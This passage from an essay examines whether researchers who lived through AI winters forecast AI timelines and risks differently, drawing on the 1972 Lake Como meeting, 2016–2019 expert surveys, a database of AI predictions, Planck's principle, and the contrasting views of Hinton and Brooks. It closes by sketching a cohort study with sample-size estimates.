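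However, their public statements may not have reflected their real opinions. In June 1972, ten men from machine intelligence research and related industries, including Michie, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss possible threats from the technology. In his account, Michie mentions the danger that city dwellers would come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. The group put off acting on the risks until machines were more capable, saying it was "too early" to speculate about the effects on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that this excuse was disingenuous and that the group was partly motivated by threats to funding.

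If that is right, researchers' apparent doubts about whether AI risk was a priority came partly from financial pressure at the time. A threat to funding could lead researchers across the field to play down the dangers of their work without changing their private views. Someone comparing published statements from different decades could then mistake the effect of this pressure for a difference between generations.

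### The same people three years later

Asking people the same question again keeps their entry year constant, so any change must come from growing older or from changing times. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this in 2019, apparently for the first time in a survey on AI progress. It contacted all 352 people who had responded in 2016, received 84 replies, and matched 49 people's new HLMI forecasts to their old ones.

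This group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. Over the same period, the date from new samples of conference authors moved only two years, from 2058 to 2060. Each new sample consists mostly of people early in their careers, so the two-year shift roughly indicates how much forecasts changed for reasons other than ageing, although the new sample in 2019 was also given a less demanding definition of HLMI. The other 12 years of the first group's shift could be due to growing older.

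An effect of that size isn't believable. If three years of extra service added 12 years to a forecast, a 30-year career would add 120, and the comparisons between junior and senior authors show nothing like that. The shift from 2062 to 2076 wasn't statistically significant, and it seems to have come from only one version of the question:

- The 27 people who gave dates for fixed probabilities became slightly more optimistic. Their median forecast for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the date from 2063 to 2059.
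- The 22 people who gave probabilities for fixed periods became more sceptical. Their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%.

When the two groups are tested separately, only the second group's change is significant (p = 0.03, compared with 0.86 for the first). Each person received a version at random, so growing older should have affected both groups.

The 68 people who judged the long-run effects of HLMI in both 2016 and 2019 barely changed their views on average. Their answers were converted to a scale from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The average was 0.48 in 2016 and changed by −0.006 by 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.17.

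These results provide little evidence about researchers who worked through an AI winter, because the people who replied in 2019 had begun their PhDs in about 2006 or 2007 on average. The three years between the surveys were also a time of rapid progress and growing investment. Measuring the effect of a winter this way would have required surveying the same researchers before and after one, for instance by questioning the 67 people from the 1972 poll again in 1980.

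### Does age predict a forecast?

Public predictions offer another way to look for an effect, because they go back much further than most surveys. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They considered the "Maes–Garreau law", which holds that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive just in time for them to see. If this were true of AI, older people would predict shorter waits, since they have fewer years left.

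The data don't fit the law well. *AI timeline predictions*, an online discussion of the database, describes a test that assumed every predictor would live to 80. Of the 65 predictions tested, 31 had AI arriving within the predictor's lifetime and 34 did not. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between people's age and their predicted wait for AI, which is practically zero.

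If long experience made people more sceptical, older people should expect AI to take longer, and the correlation should be positive. But a correlation from about 65 predictions would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.26 to 0.23, so a modest effect in either direction is possible. Older people's hope of living to see AI could also shorten their predictions while memories of failure lengthen them, and the two effects could cancel out.

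Age in this database is not a reliable indicator of whether someone worked through an AI winter. A 60-year-old who made a prediction in 1970 had not seen one, while a 45-year-old who made a prediction in 2010 could have trained during the second. The database also includes non-experts as well as experts, and public predictions may come mainly from people with striking views.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace reported the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The mistake did not involve the paper's test of age.

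Historians and philosophers of science have studied the broader question of whether older scientists resist new ideas. The physicist Max Planck suggested that a new theory wins because its opponents eventually die. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in *Planck's Principle* (1978) by examining how 67 British scientists reacted to Darwin's theory of evolution. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in whether they had accepted the theory by 1869, ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

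That is a weaker effect than Planck's remark implies, but it needn't be trivial. Explaining 10% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32. In a group that split evenly over a theory, this could mean that 66% of the younger half accepted it and 34% of the older half did. The comparison with AI is also loose, because Darwin's contemporaries were judging a theory and the evidence for it, whereas AI researchers are forecasting something that hasn't happened. And the study measured age, not the experience of seeing a field's promises fail.

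### Geoffrey Hinton and Rodney Brooks

Hinton and Brooks both worked through the second AI winter but responded to it differently. Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, shortly before the first winter, and Brooks finished his at Stanford in 1981.

Hinton changed his mind late in his career. In May 2023 he told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and added, "Obviously, I no longer think that." He has since become one of the best-known people warning about the dangers of AI. In 2024 he co-authored an article in Science with Stuart Russell and others on managing extreme risks from AI.

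Brooks has remained doubtful. In January 2018 he published a list of predictions with specific dates, and he reviews the list each year. He expected that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

Hinton had trained before the first winter when he made both his old forecast and his new one, so that training can't explain why they differ. He attributed the change to recent progress in AI. Brooks saw the same progress and drew a different conclusion, possibly because of their different specialisms. The recent successes came from neural networks, which Hinton had championed when they were unfashionable, while Brooks has spent his career on robots, which have to work in the physical world. Hinton may also have learned from the AI winters that sceptics can be wrong about a promising method.

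These cases show that living through an AI winter doesn't force researchers into either view, but we can't tell from them how common each view is. Journalists seek out famous people, and a pioneer who becomes alarmed by his own field makes a better story than one whose opinion hasn't changed. If only 5% of the 193 AAAI fellows in Etzioni's survey shared Hinton's current view, journalists would still have nine or ten of them to interview.

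### A study that could answer the question

A better study would choose people by when they entered AI. Researchers could take authors' names from conference proceedings of the late 1970s, the mid-1980s, the early 1990s and later, then trace as many of those people as possible. This would also find people who had left the field.

The study would then match people from different periods who trained in the same specialism and country. It would include separate questions about timelines, danger and priority, because a winter could easily affect views on one without affecting views on the others.

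The study would also need to record what happened to each person during the winters. Some lost funding or a job, some changed specialism, and others hardly noticed. Researchers could then compare people who entered the field in the same year and answered in the same year, but had different experiences. Their age, period and cohort would be the same, so these couldn't explain a difference in their views. The comparison still wouldn't be perfect, since the people who lost funding may have had more ambitious projects or weaker results to begin with.

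The study would be feasible for timelines. If forecasts vary as much as they did in 2016, it would need about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group's forecasts are one and a half times as long as the other's. That would take about 340 invitations per group at the AAAI fellows' response rate of 41%, or 1,400 at the 10% rate of highly cited authors in 2023. Differences in risk estimates would be harder to detect, since distinguishing 58% from 48% takes about 390 people in each group. There may not be enough surviving veterans of the 1970s who are willing to answer.

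Finally, the study would question the same people every few years, to see whether veterans and newcomers respond differently to the same events. It could build on some earlier surveys. Müller and Bostrom sent individual links to most of the people they invited, so they knew who had responded, and they suggested repeating the questionnaire later. If Etzioni kept the answers of the 44 fellows who gave their names, he could ask them again. The study would have to start soon to include researchers who worked through the first winter, because someone who began a PhD at 23 in 1974 is now about 75.
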